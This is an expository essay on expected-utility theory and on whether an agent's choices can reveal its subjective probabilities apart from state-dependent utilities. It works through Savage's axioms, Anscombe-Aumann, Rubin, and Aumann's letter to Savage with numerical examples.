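# Separating an agent's concern for consequences from its subjective probabilities in expected-utility theory

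## Acts, beliefs and utilities in expected-utility theory

Expected-utility theory is the standard account, in economics, statistics and philosophy, of rational choice under uncertainty. It describes an agent with two sets of numbers, which represent how likely the agent thinks each possibility is and how much it values what it would get in that case. An option's worth is the sum of likelihood times value over all the possibilities. An observer who watches the agent choose learns which options have the larger sums. Economists and philosophers have disagreed for decades about whether the observer can also work out the two factors in each product, and so separate what the agent believes from what it cares about.

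Much of the vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972, first published 1954) imagined a cook finishing an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, will go to waste unless it goes into the omelet. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The table shows the outcome in each case, with an invented number for how much the cook likes it.

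| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet (10) | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed (0) |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash (6) |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed (6) | five-egg omelet (7) |

Each column is a *state*, one complete way the uncertain facts that affect the results of the acts may turn out. Each entry is a *consequence*, what the agent gets from an act in a given state. An *act* is a whole row, which assigns a consequence to every state. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil the omelet, Savage's remedy is to add states, one for each combination of answers, so that the columns represent all the uncertainty.

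A *credence* is the agent's degree of belief, or subjective probability, that something is true, and a *utility* is a number for how much the agent values a consequence. Writing p(s) for the credence in state s, f(s) for the consequence of act f in that state and u for utility, the expected utility of f is

EU(f) = Σ p(s) × u(f(s)), summed over all states s.

Suppose the cook's credence that the egg is good is 0.9. Breaking it into the bowl then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0, breaking it into the saucer has 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.7, and throwing it away has 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 7 = 6.1, so the cook should use the bowl. The saucer would be best if the credence were between 1/4 and 6/7, and throwing the egg away would be best if it were below 1/4. But a change of taste can have the same effect as a change of belief. If the cook minded washing up less, so that the two saucer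 consequences had utilities of 9.5 and 6.5, the saucer would have an expected utility of 9.2 and would be best even with a credence of 0.9. Someone who sees the cook reach for a saucer cannot tell whether the cook's beliefs or tastes have changed.

The zero and unit of utility are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Doubling every number in the table and adding five would not change the order of the three acts.

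Bets provide a more direct way to measure credences. A *betting quotient* is the price, as a share of the prize, at which the agent is indifferent between buying and selling a bet. If a ticket pays a dollar if the egg is good, and the cook is indifferent between buying and selling it for 90 cents, the quotient is 0.9. If p is the cook's credence that the egg is good, buying at price q gains 1 − q with probability p and loses q with probability 1 − p. The expected gain is therefore p(1 − q) − (1 − p)q = p − q, which is zero exactly when q equals p. The calculation assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the cook whether the egg is good or rotten, and that utility is proportional to money over small sums.

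### From choices to numbers

Theorists of choice did not want simply to assume that people have such numbers in their heads. Suppes, in *The Role of Subjective Probability and Utility in Decision-Making*, attributed their caution to the many controversies over what probability is, which led those most concerned with foundations to insist on inferring numerical probabilities from a pattern of qualitative decisions. This inference relies on a *representation theorem*, a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility. The agent does not have to calculate expected utilities, as long as its preferences are the same as if it did.

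Frank Ramsey made the first attempt in "Truth and Probability" (1926), which Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, describes as a proposal for measuring credences together with a somewhat incomplete representation theorem. Ramsey started from an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth the agent does not care about for its own sake. If the agent prefers prize a to prize b, but is indifferent between getting a if the proposition is true and b if it is false, and the reverse, its credence in the proposition must be one half. Even-chance gambles on that proposition yield a scale of utility. If the agent is indifferent between a gamble on "a or d" and one on "b or c", then u(a) + u(d) = u(b) + u(c), so the step from b up to a is as large as the step from d up to c. Ramsey could then use these utilities to measure any other credence. If the agent is indifferent between b for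 certain and a gamble that yields a if some proposition q is true and c if it is false, its credence in q is (u(b) − u(c)) / (u(a) − u(c)).

Bruno de Finetti (1937) took the betting quotient as the measure of belief and showed why quotients should obey the laws of probability. Someone with a quotient of 0.6 on the egg's being good and 0.6 on its being rotten will pay $1.20 for two tickets that together return exactly one dollar, and so will lose 20 cents whether the egg is good or rotten. In the 1947 edition of their book on game theory, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern instead took probabilities as given, as with a roulette wheel, and derived utilities from an agent's ranking of lotteries. Their main condition was independence, which requires that mixing each of two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, not change which of the two the agent prefers.

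Savage built on both de Finetti and von Neumann and Morgenstern to derive the expected-utility rule from a ranking of acts alone, without taking either probabilities or utilities as given (Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2022, *David Schmeidler’s contributions to decision theory*).

### Savage's axioms

Savage stated seven postulates, P1 to P7. Under P1 the agent can rank any two acts, ties included, and the ranking is transitive, so if f is no better than g and g is no better than h, then f is no better than h.

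P2 is the formal version of the sure-thing principle. In Savage's example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Republican candidate would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrat would, so he should buy it without waiting to find out who wins. Under P2, if two acts have the same consequences outside some event (a set of states), replacing those consequences with any others, the same for both acts, does not change how the acts are ranked. A preference "given" an event can therefore be defined as the preference between two acts that differ only on that event.

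It also gives Savage a definition of the impossible in terms of choice. An event is *null* if the agent is indifferent between any two acts that differ only within it, and a state is null if its consequences make no difference to any of the agent's preferences. Savage read nullness as virtual impossibility, except when every event is null. In that case, he remarked, it would be odd to conclude that the agent thinks everything impossible; the agent "simply doesn't care what happens to him". He set this case aside as uninteresting, and P5 rules it out by requiring that the agent strictly prefer some consequence to another.

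The axioms P3 and P4 bear most directly on separating value from likelihood. P3 uses *constant acts*, which give the same consequence in every state. If the agent prefers one constant act to another, it must have the same preference given any event that is not null. Learning that such an event has occurred can therefore never reverse a preference between prizes or turn it into indifference.

Ordinary goods break this rule, as Savage's own example shows. Someone going on a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket but not both. She prefers the bathing suit, but would prefer the racket if she learned that the picnic was to be nowhere near water. Savage answered that the consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while the friends swim, rather than simply having a bathing suit. He argued that once the description of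 a consequence includes everything she cares about, its value no longer depends on the state.

Gaifman and Liu point out in *Context-dependent Utilities* that Savage's derivation of utility tacitly assumes that every consequence has a constant act, one that yields it in every state. For example, some act would have to produce the six-egg omelet even when the sixth egg is rotten, and another would have to produce the refreshing swim even where there is no water. P3 becomes more plausible as Savage describes a consequence more fully, but it then makes less sense to suppose that the consequence could occur in other states. Gaifman and Liu offer a repair that needs only two constant acts, for problems with finitely many acts, events and consequences.

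P4 concerns bets. To bet on an event is to choose an act that gives a better prize if the event occurs than if it does not. Under P4, the agent prefers to bet on the same one of two events whatever the prizes are. Suppose that, for a dollar prize, someone would rather bet that the brown egg is good than that the white egg is. Savage thought it unreasonable for that person to switch eggs when the prize drops to a penny. He granted that a person might not bother to think carefully for a penny, and dealt with this by pretending that thinking takes no time or effort.

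P4 excludes some cases that P3 allows. Karni and colleagues use the example of a fur coat and a short-sleeved shirt, whose order a resident of a cold place would reverse if the temperature soared. That reversal already violates P3. Suppose instead that she prefers the coat in all weathers, but only slightly on a mild day and greatly in a blizzard. Her credence is 0.5 in a mild day and 0.4 in a blizzard, and the coat beats the shirt by one unit of utility on the mild day and by five in the blizzard. If money is worth the same to her in both, she will bet on the mild day when the prizes are $100 and $10. When the prizes are the coat and the shirt, a bet on the mild day adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the expected utility of having the shirt in every state, while a bet on the blizzard adds 0.4 × 5 = 2, so she bets on the blizzard. She ranks the prizes the same way in every state, as P3 requires, but which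 event she prefers to bet on depends on the prizes, which violates P4.

When P4 holds, Savage can define one event as more probable than another for an agent if the agent would rather bet on it. In his thought experiment with the brown and white eggs, the experimenter also promises to exchange both eggs for good ones whatever happens. Without that promise, the person would have reasons besides the bet to care which egg was good, and their choice of bet would no longer reflect only their opinion about which one was.

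P6 makes it possible to turn this order into numbers. It requires that, whenever the agent strictly prefers one act to another, the agent can divide the states into events so small that changing either act on any one of them, even to the best or worst consequence available, leaves the preference unchanged. Tosses of a coin that the agent firmly believes to be fair supply such divisions. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely sequences. If the agent would rather bet on the egg being good than on any 921 of them, but would rather bet on any 922 of them than on the egg, its credence that the egg is good is between 0.899 and 0.901. P7 extends the theory to acts with infinitely many different consequences.

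Utilities are derived after probabilities, which reverses Ramsey's order. We can assign utility 1 to the six-egg omelet and utility 0 to the loss of all the eggs. The five-egg omelet with a saucer to wash then has utility 0.6 if the cook is indifferent between having it for certain and a gamble that yields the six-egg omelet with probability 0.6 and the loss of all the eggs otherwise.

### What the theorem establishes

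Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, gives the result in a simplified form with finitely many states, though Savage's own proof needs infinitely many. An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms has a probability function p and a utility function u such that, for any two acts f and g,

the agent weakly prefers f to g if and only if Σ p(s) × u(f(s)) ≥ Σ p(s) × u(g(s)).

The function p is unique, and u is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, so another function v can replace u exactly when v = au + b for some positive number a and some number b. Both claims assume that utility is state-independent, meaning that the same u applies in every state. This assumption is part of the form of the representation and does not follow from the axioms.

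Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann (1963) reached the same formula with a shorter derivation that makes clear where the probabilities come from. Their acts have two stages. First, a horse race with no given odds determines the state. The winner of a bet on the race then receives a ticket for a roulette lottery with known chances instead of cash. Because the lotteries provide fine gradations of probability, a finite number of states is enough.

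Applying von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions to these two-stage acts gives a sum with one term for each state, Σ U(s, f(s)), where f(s) is now a roulette ticket and U(s, f(s)) is its expected utility on a scale specific to state s. This sum does not yet include probabilities of states. Anscombe and Aumann then add an axiom much like P3, under which the agent ranks roulette tickets the same way in every state that is not null. Two expected-utility scales that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in zero and unit, so each state's scale must have the form b(s) × u + a(s), with one common u. The terms a(s) add the same total to every act, so they do not affect the ranking. Dividing each multiplier b(s) by the sum of all the multipliers gives the agent's subjective probabilities, which add up to one. If there are only two states, and the difference between a good ticket and a bad one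 counts three times as much in the state where the first horse wins as in the other, the agent's probability for the first horse is 3/4.

### Three senses of separation

"Can belief and value be separated?" may be a question about behaviour, about psychology or about rationality.

The behavioural version of the separation question is whether an observer who knew all of an agent's choices could determine both its credences and its utilities. Machina and Schmeidler (1992), in *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, use this sense of separation when they describe the goal of deriving probability from choice as separating a decision maker's beliefs from their preferences, by which they mean attitudes toward risk. The answer may depend on which acts the agent can rank and on what evidence besides choices the observer may use.

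A psychologist could ask whether a mind contains two distinct attitudes, believing and valuing, for the numbers to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* allow that an agent might satisfy Savage's axioms although its preferences are quite disconnected from its actual beliefs and desires, but still treat expected utility as probably the best explanation of such preferences. Ramsey's 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, gave up the psychological reading of subjective probability he had given in "Truth and Probability" and took probability instead as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximize expected utility. Savage was willing to count families, corporations and nations as "persons", and an economist may well find a unique pair of probability and utility functions for a corporation without supposing that it has a mind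 with separate attitudes of believing and valuing. Conversely, a human being might feel expectation and desire as entirely different things and still reveal only their product in choice.

The remaining version concerns whether credences and utilities are subject to different norms of rationality. One possible difference is that evidence constrains credences but nothing constrains tastes. Savage was unsure of this. He doubted the view he called "necessary", on which two reasonable people with the same tastes and the same information would act alike, leaving no room for personal differences in probability. He believed that decisions involve something besides taste that, like taste, is not open to dispute. His axioms were a means to "police my own decisions for consistency", and an agent can be consistent but badly informed. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, distinguish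 two purposes for which philosophers have used representation theorems, and argue that the theorems can serve neither. One is to characterize what credences and utilities are, and the other is to justify the rules that credences should be probabilities and that agents should maximize expected utility.

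## How a weight of concern can be moved between utility and probability

Expected utility multiplies probability by value, so tripling the value of every consequence in one state changes an agent's choices in the same way as tripling the odds of that state. This makes it hard for an observer to infer the agent's credences from its choices.

A *concern weight*, written c(s), is a multiplier for how much the agent cares about what it gets in state s, apart from how likely s is. Getting consequence x in state s then has a utility of c(s) × u(x), where u is the same function in every state, and the expected utility of an act f is

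EU(f) = Σ p(s) × c(s) × u(f(s)).

Suppose that all the weights are positive, and let K be the sum of the products p(s) × c(s) over all states. Define a new function q by

q(s) = p(s) × c(s) / K.

The values of q are never negative and add up to one, so q has the form of a probability function. Replacing p(s) × c(s) with K × q(s) in the first formula gives

EU(f) = K × Σ q(s) × u(f(s)).

K is the same positive number for every act, so it does not affect the ranking. An agent with credences p and concern weights c therefore ranks all acts exactly as an agent with credences q who cares equally about every state does. For the first agent, the multiplier b(s) in Anscombe and Aumann's derivation is the product p(s) × c(s), so their method yields q instead of p.

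A concern weight measures how much the differences between consequences in a state matter, regardless of how good or bad the state is. Someone may dread a state because of a misery that no available act can prevent. That misery changes the expected utility of every act by the same amount, so it does not affect their ranking.

### A bet on a storm

Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.1 that a storm will damage her house. Money would be worth three times as much to her after the damage, because she would need it for repairs. She can buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the damage occurs. At a price of x dollars she gains 1 − x if it does and loses x if it does not, so her expected gain in utility is

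0.1 × 3 × (1 − x) − 0.9 × 1 × x = 0.3 − 1.2x.

This is zero when x = 0.3/1.2 = 0.25, so her betting quotient is 0.25, although her credence is only 0.1. Her neighbour has a credence of 0.25 in the same damage and values money equally in both states. His expected gain from the ticket is 0.25 × (1 − x) − 0.75 × x = 0.25 − x. Hers is 1.2 times his at every price, so they accept and refuse the same offers. If an insurer charges 20 cents for each dollar of cover, both will buy. Only the neighbour thinks the risk is greater than one in five, though the insurer might conclude that both do.

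The calculation is simpler in odds. The odds at which the woman bets are the odds she believes in multiplied by the ratio of her concern weights. Her credence of 0.1 is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by three gives 3 to 9, or a quotient of 0.25. Many other agents would have the same quotient:

| Credence in the damage | Worth of a dollar after damage, compared with no damage | Betting quotient |
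|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33 times | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 3 times | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | equal | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | one third | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | one twenty-seventh | 0.25 |

An observer who knew one of the first two columns could work out the other, but the bets reveal neither.

### Replacing one set of credences with another

The table is a case of a more general result. Take an agent whose utility really is the same in every state, and let q be any probability function that gives every state a positive probability. If p does so too, then for every state and consequence

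p(s) × u(x) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(x).

Replacing the probability p(s) of each state s with q(s), and multiplying the utility in that state by p(s)/q(s), leaves expected utility unchanged. The ratio p(s)/q(s) acts as a concern weight. In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) uses this identity to show that an expected-utility maximizer's choices are compatible with any q that is positive wherever p is, including one that makes all the states equally likely.

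In his example, an agent is indifferent between two bets, whatever the prizes x and y are. The first gives x if an event occurs and y if it does not, and the second gives y if the event occurs and x if it does not. If prizes are worth the same to the agent whether or not the event occurs, its probability must be 1/2. But its probability could also be 1/3, if prizes are worth twice as much when it occurs. The first bet is then worth 1/3 × 2u(x) + 2/3 × u(y), which is the same when x and y are swapped.

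Ramsey's ethically neutral proposition is of this kind. He apparently required neutrality so that prizes would be worth the same whether the proposition was true or false. Baccelli objects that Ramsey simply assumes this, since the indifference alone does not show that the prizes have equal value in both cases. An agent could also be neutral about whether a proposition is true and still care more about its winnings if the proposition is true.

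Further axioms about preferences do not help to choose between p and q, because both describe the same ranking of acts. Savage's probabilities are unique only because he requires the same utility function u in every state, and whether utility counts as the same across states can depend on whether the prizes are in dollars or yen.

Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, accept this. Because only the product of probability and utility affects choice, they write it as a single function V for each state, so that the value of an act f is the sum of V(s, f(s)) over the states s. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that such functions exist if there are finitely many states, at least three of them not null, and preferences over monetary acts are continuous, increasing in money and consistent with the sure-thing principle. Wakker and Zank extend the result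 to infinitely many states by dropping P4, Savage's axiom about bets, and keeping his other conditions.

An agent described in this way can still learn. When it finds out that the true state lies in some event, it drops the terms for states outside that event and ranks its acts by the remaining terms. Wakker and Zank take this to suggest that Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising credences on new evidence, depends more on the sure-thing principle than on having prior probabilities.

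It also means that evidence may not reveal the difference between the woman and her neighbour. Suppose they hear a storm warning that both consider twice as likely if the damage is coming as if it is not. Her credence rises from 0.1 to 2/11, or about 0.18, and his from 0.25 to 0.4. Her odds of 2 to 9, multiplied by three, give her a betting quotient of 0.4 as well. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, make the point generally: two representations of the same preferences still yield the same preferences after an update, although their posterior probabilities differ.

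A single set of probabilities is useful to economists because many of their theorems involve expected returns. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1965 that a risk-averse investor will put some money into a risky asset exactly when its expected return is higher than that of a safe one. If the investor's utility depends on the state, this condition has no definite meaning, since the expected return can be positive under p and negative under q. Karni and Schmeidler restore the theorem by choosing the units of utility so that, at the investor's present wealth, a small extra gain is worth the same in every state. This convention moves all the concern weights into the probabilities.

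For the woman in the storm example, the convention gives the damage a probability of 0.25. Suppose an asset pays her $4 if the damage occurs and loses her $1 if it does not. At a probability of 0.25 its expected gain is 25 cents, but at her actual credence of 0.1 its expected loss is 50 cents. She will buy some of it, as Arrow's theorem predicts if we use the probability 0.25. Karni and Schmeidler warn that these probabilities need not represent what the investor believes, and that they vary with wealth. If the woman inherited enough money that a dollar would be worth only twice as much to her after the damage, the conventional probability would drop to 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18, while her credence stayed at 0.1.

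### Arrow and Rubin

Arrow encountered the problem in his work on insurance. *Optimal Insurance and Generalized Deductibles* (Arrow 1973) develops a theory of insurance demand in which the marginal utility of income, the value of a little extra money, can vary with the state. If utility is the same in every state, the best policy keeps income from falling below a critical level. If it varies, the best policy keeps the marginal utility of income from rising above a certain level. Payments then go to the states where an extra dollar matters most, which need not be those where the policyholder is poorest.

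Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, note that Arrow, in the 1974 version of this work, was careful to assume objective probabilities for the states, because the existing theory of subjective probability did not cover state-dependent preferences. He also claimed that observation could not uniquely separate tastes from beliefs when preferences depend on the state. Karni and Schmeidler reply that this depends on how far a theorist may reasonably restrict behaviour.

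The statistician Herman Rubin derived the inseparability of utility and probability from a weak set of axioms. Rubin (2011), in *Prior Bayes*, dates his result to 1947. He gave an unpublished lecture on it in 1964 and published a paper in 1987 with "the non-separability of utility from prior" in its title. The prior is the probability distribution over the unknown states.

According to Wechsler's *Rationality in Rubin's Sense* (1991), Rubin made his axioms as weak as he could because he wanted a consistent alternative to Bayesian behaviour, that is, to maximizing expected utility with subjective probabilities. He started from a function that gives the person's choice from each set of available actions, rather than from a ranking of acts. The person may always choose among the available actions at random, using something like a roulette wheel.

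Rubin's first axiom requires that the person be able to choose from any set of one, two or three actions. The next requires that the choice stay the same if the set is narrowed without removing any of the chosen actions. Another, which Rubin called "nature isn't against you", requires that a person who will face one of several problems, picked at random, choose for each problem independently of the others. Two more axioms deal with infinite sets and continuity.

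Together these imply that the person has a utility function for each known state, unique except for its zero and unit. A sixth axiom, equivalent to Savage's sure-thing principle, connects the choices for known states with the choice when the state is unknown. It follows that the utility of an act under uncertainty is a weighted sum of its utilities in the separate states (or an integral, if there are infinitely many):

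U(f) = Σ w(s) × U(s, f(s)).

The weights w(s) do not have to be probabilities. The axioms don't fix the unit of utility in one state relative to the unit in another, so we could halve all the utilities in a state and double its weight without changing any choice. Even if the person has a prior probability for each state, w(s) is that probability multiplied by a factor that depends on the unit of utility in that state.

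Wechsler explains that Rubin weakened the axioms partly because of a comparison with group decisions. Going from a known state to an unknown one is formally the same as going from one person to a group. Different people's utilities generally have no common scale, so a member's weight in the group's decision could reflect either the member's importance or the unit used to measure their utility. In the storm example, the woman after the damage and the woman without it are like two members of such a group. We can infer from her choices that their relative weights are 1 to 3, but not how much of this comes from the chance of a storm and how much from the value of a dollar.

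Rubin did not regard this as a reason to give up maximizing utility. His weights still rank every act, and he held that behaviour can be coherent and Bayesian without separating probability from utility. People may use separate probabilities and utilities, or adopt further axioms that imply a separation, but his axioms do not require one.

### Where the trade breaks down

A concern weight can be moved freely between utility and probability only if it meets three conditions, each of which can fail: it must be positive, multiply a utility function common to all states, and not depend on the act.

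**Zero weights.** Suppose a man with no family has a credence of 0.2 that he will die within the year, and does not care what happens to his money if he does. The product of credence and concern is 0.2 × 0 = 0 for death and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for survival, so death has probability zero under q. Like a man certain of surviving, he will refuse life insurance at any price and will pay anything up to a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if he lives.

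Karni and Schmeidler point out that an agent may be indifferent to everything it might get in a state either because it gives the state a probability of zero or because it is indifferent between any two prizes in that state. Savage considered the second explanation only for the case where every event is null, but it can apply to each state separately. Karni and Schmeidler therefore call a state "null" only if the agent gives it a probability of zero. They can make this distinction because their theory also uses the agent's preferences among hypothetical lotteries.

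Moving the weight into probability is also irreversible here, because the weight is zero. If it were positive, an observer who knew c(s) could recover p(s) from q(s). With a weight of zero, q(s) is zero whether the man's credence in his death is 0.001 or 0.9. No rescaling of q(s) can recover p(s), since the factor p(s)/q(s) would require division by zero.

**Negative weights.** Karni and Schmeidler mention someone strolling in the park who prefers to carry an umbrella if it rains and not to carry one if it is sunny. Let u be 1 for carrying the umbrella and 0 for not carrying it, with a concern weight of 1 in rain and −1 in sunshine. If the credence in rain is 0.3, multiplying each weight by the credence in that weather gives 0.3 and −0.7, which add up to −0.4. Dividing by that sum gives "probabilities" of −0.75 for rain and 1.75 for sunshine. No probability function can replace these weights,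 because a probability can reduce the importance of a preference but cannot reverse it.

This failure is visible in the person's choices, which violate Savage's P3, as the picnic choices did. The choices still do not reveal the credence in rain, because a credence of 0.3 with weights of 1 and −1 gives the same ranking as a credence of 0.5 with weights of 0.6 and −1.4. The observer can tell the sign of each weight but not its size.

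A concern weight changes the unit of utility in a state, and a constant added in that state changes the zero. Utility functions in different states may also have different shapes, which no change of unit and zero can produce. In Karni and Schmeidler's life insurance example, the insured person's utility for money is linear while they are alive but proportional to the square root of the amount after they die, perhaps because a living person can cope better with random losses.

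Suppose the person is alive in event F, which has probability 1/20, and dead in event G, which has probability 1/3. With a prize of $100, a bet on F has expected utility 100/20 = 5 and a bet on G has 10/3, or about 3.3, so the person bets on F. With a prize of $25, the bet on F has expected utility 25/20 = 1.25 and the bet on G has 5/3, or about 1.7, so the person bets on G. If utility were the same in every state, the first choice would require F to be more probable than G, and the second would require the opposite. The choices therefore violate P4, as in the case of the fur coat and the shirt.

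Wakker and Zank describe this as a failure of cardinal state independence, though ordinal state independence still holds. More money is better in every state, so the order of the prizes never changes, but the relative sizes of the utility differences between them do. An even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected utility of 50 on the linear scale, compared with 36 for a certain $36, but only 5 on the square-root scale, compared with 6. Someone with these utilities ranks roulette tickets differently in the two events, which Anscombe and Aumann's axiom forbids.

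Karni and Schmeidler also replace P4 with a weaker axiom under which the states fall into a finite number of blocks, such as "alive" and "dead", and P4 holds for pairs of events within the same block. The person's preferences then have an expected-utility representation. If we assume that utility does not vary within a block, the relative probabilities of the events inside it are unique. But the probabilities of the blocks can be any positive numbers that add up to one, as long as the utilities are adjusted to match. An insurer might then learn from the person's preferences that they think death in winter is twice as likely as death in summer, but not how likely they think death is.

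The derivation of q assumed that each state has the same concern weight for every act. An agent might instead think two states equally likely but give a weight of 3 to the state in which an act has its worse consequence, and a weight of 1 to the other. An act with utilities of 10 in the first state and 0 in the second is then worth 0.5 × 1 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 × 0 = 5, and so is the act with those utilities reversed. An act with a utility of 4 in both states is worth 0.5 × 1 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 8, so the agent prefers it to the other two.

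No fixed q gives this ranking with the same utilities. Indifference between the first two acts requires a probability of 1/2 for each state, which would make each of those acts worth 5 and the third worth only 4. The agent's choices fit a theory called maxmin expected utility, in which an agent has a set of probability functions instead of one and judges each act by its lowest expected utility across the set. Here the set contains every function that gives the first state a probability between 1/4 and 3/4.

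Baccelli observes that most theories that depart from expected utility can take this form, with probabilities that vary from act to act. Replacing those probabilities with others would generally require concern weights that also vary with the act. In one of his numerical examples, the weight for the first state would have to be 2/3 for one act and 1/4 for another. Assuming that utility may depend on the state but not on the act therefore rules out some sets of probabilities, so act-dependent probabilities can serve as evidence about belief.

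That assumption may be wrong for acts that change how much of the agent's concern is at stake, such as acts that create copies of the agent. If probability and utility can both vary with the act, Baccelli considers the problem hopeless in every standard framework, because each act can then be reweighted separately in the same way.

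## What Savage's axioms exclude and what they leave open

Savage's axioms exclude someone who wants an umbrella in rain but not in sunshine, because P3 requires an agent to rank two prizes the same way in both. They allow someone who always wants more money but would care three times as much about it after a storm. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, attributes a common misunderstanding of this partly to two similar-sounding terms. An agent has *state-independent preferences* if it satisfies axioms such as P3 and P4. It has *state-independent utility* if a prize is worth the same to it in every state. When an agent satisfies all of Savage's axioms, a description with state-independent utility always fits its choices but may be false of the agent.

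To see why, take an agent with credences p, a positive concern weight c(s) for each state, and a common utility function u. Let W(E) be the sum of p(s) × c(s) over the states in an event E. If the agent gets a better prize x instead of y throughout E, and nothing else changes, its expected utility rises by

W(E) × (u(x) − u(y)).

W(E) is positive whenever the agent's credence in E is positive. The agent therefore prefers x to y given any such event, as P3 requires.

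A bet on E gives x if E occurs and y if it does not, so its expected utility exceeds that of having y in every state by the same amount. The expected utility of a bet on E minus that of a bet on another event F is

(W(E) − W(F)) × (u(x) − u(y)).

Changing the prizes changes the size of the second factor but not its sign, so the agent bets on the event with the larger W whatever the prizes are. P4 therefore holds too.

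The other axioms hold because the agent ranks acts exactly as if it had different credences and cared equally about every state. P6 also requires an upper limit on the concern weights, so that we can still use long runs of coin tosses to define events that make as little difference as we like.

Any stricter axiom that excluded this agent would also exclude the person with different credences who makes the same choices. Baccelli agrees with the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld and his co-authors that the assumption of state-independent utility is "ineffable in Savage's language of preference over acts".

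### Aumann's letter

The game theorist Robert Aumann put the difficulty to Savage with a story about a man whose wife faces a dangerous operation. The man loves his wife, and money would be worth less to him if she died. His bets on the operation will therefore make him look more hopeful than he is. The story appears in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987), which became public only when the economist Jacques Drèze printed the correspondence in a book of essays.

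Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, develops the case of Mrs. Smith, who is considering an operation that will either cure her for good or kill her. Her husband is a surgeon who knows the procedure, so she would like his opinion before she agrees to it. A decision theorist offers to infer his opinion from his bets.

Suppose Mr. Smith's credence that she will survive is 1/2, and that he would enjoy everything half as much after her death. Let a dollar be worth one unit of utility to him if she survives and half a unit if she dies. A ticket that pays a dollar if she survives has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and a ticket that pays a dollar if she dies has 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A ticket on a fair coin pays a dollar with probability 1/2 whether she lives or dies, so it has 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.375.

 

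He would therefore prefer a bet on her survival to a bet on the coin, and a bet on the coin to a bet on her death, although he thinks all three are equally likely to pay. Savage's method gives her survival a probability of 0.5/0.75, or 2/3.

Baccelli varies Mr. Smith's reaction to his wife's death to find out which reactions the axioms can detect.

| Mr. Smith if his wife dies | Utility of x dollars after her death | Axiom he violates | Result of Savage's method |
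|---|---|---|---|
| grows cautious | √x | P4 | no consistent ranking of events by likelihood |
| turns ascetic | −x | P3 | her death ranks below an impossible event |
| is devastated | the same for every x | none | her death has probability zero |
| is downhearted | x/2 | none | her death has too low a probability |

The ascetic husband would rather have less money than more if his wife dies. Suppose his credence in her survival is 2/3. He still prefers more money when he receives it whether or not she survives, since an extra dollar is then worth 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. But a dollar bet on her death is worth −1/3, while a dollar bet on something impossible is worth nothing, so he prefers to bet on the impossible. His choices satisfy P4, because the stakes never change which event he would rather bet on. Baccelli concludes that P3 and P4 are independent, and that theorists should stop calling them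 "ordinal" and "cardinal" state independence, since those names suggest that anyone who satisfies P4 must also satisfy P3.

The devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy every axiom. Baccelli uses them to restate what Savage's theorem establishes about belief when we do not assume state-independent utility. We can infer from an agent's choices only that the agent gives every non-null event a positive probability. We cannot even infer that the agent thinks one event more likely than another.

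Choices reveal much more about desire than about belief. Baccelli points out that multiplying all the utilities in a state by a positive number does not change the order of the prizes, the order of the differences in utility between them, or the usual index of risk aversion. An economist who watches the downhearted husband's choices can find out how averse he is to risk, which is the same whether his wife lives or dies, but not how likely he thinks she is to die.

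### Savage's reply

Savage answered the letter later that month. As Tsakas reports, he called the problem "serious" but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". His remedy, as with the picnic, was to describe the consequences more fully. On this view, if Mr. Smith wins the $50, the consequence is either that he has $50 and still has his wife or that he has $50 and has lost her.

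Once the survival of Mr. Smith's wife is part of the consequence, we can ask him to compare two new acts. Under one, she lives if the operation succeeds and dies if it fails. Under the other, she lives if a fair coin lands heads and dies if it lands tails, however the operation goes. If he is indifferent, and her life is worth the same to him in every state, his credence in success must be 1/2. The value of money to him after her death no longer affects this comparison.

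But the husband must now imagine that the operation fails, which by hypothesis kills his wife, and that she is nevertheless alive. Savage was willing to imagine this. He wrote that he could contemplate the wife dying medically and yet returning to her husband in good health, and that he would not mind being hanged if it did not harm his health or reputation.

The number of impossible acts grows quickly with the number of states. With two prizes, $0 and $50, and two results of the operation, there are four full consequences and 4 × 4 = 16 ways to assign one of them to each result. Only 2 × 2 = 4 of these are possible. If there are n states and each full consequence includes the state in which it occurs, only one act in nⁿ is possible, which is one in 27 for three states and one in ten billion for ten. The impossible acts include all the constant acts on which Savage's axioms rely, since "$50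 and she has survived" cannot be the consequence of a fatal operation.

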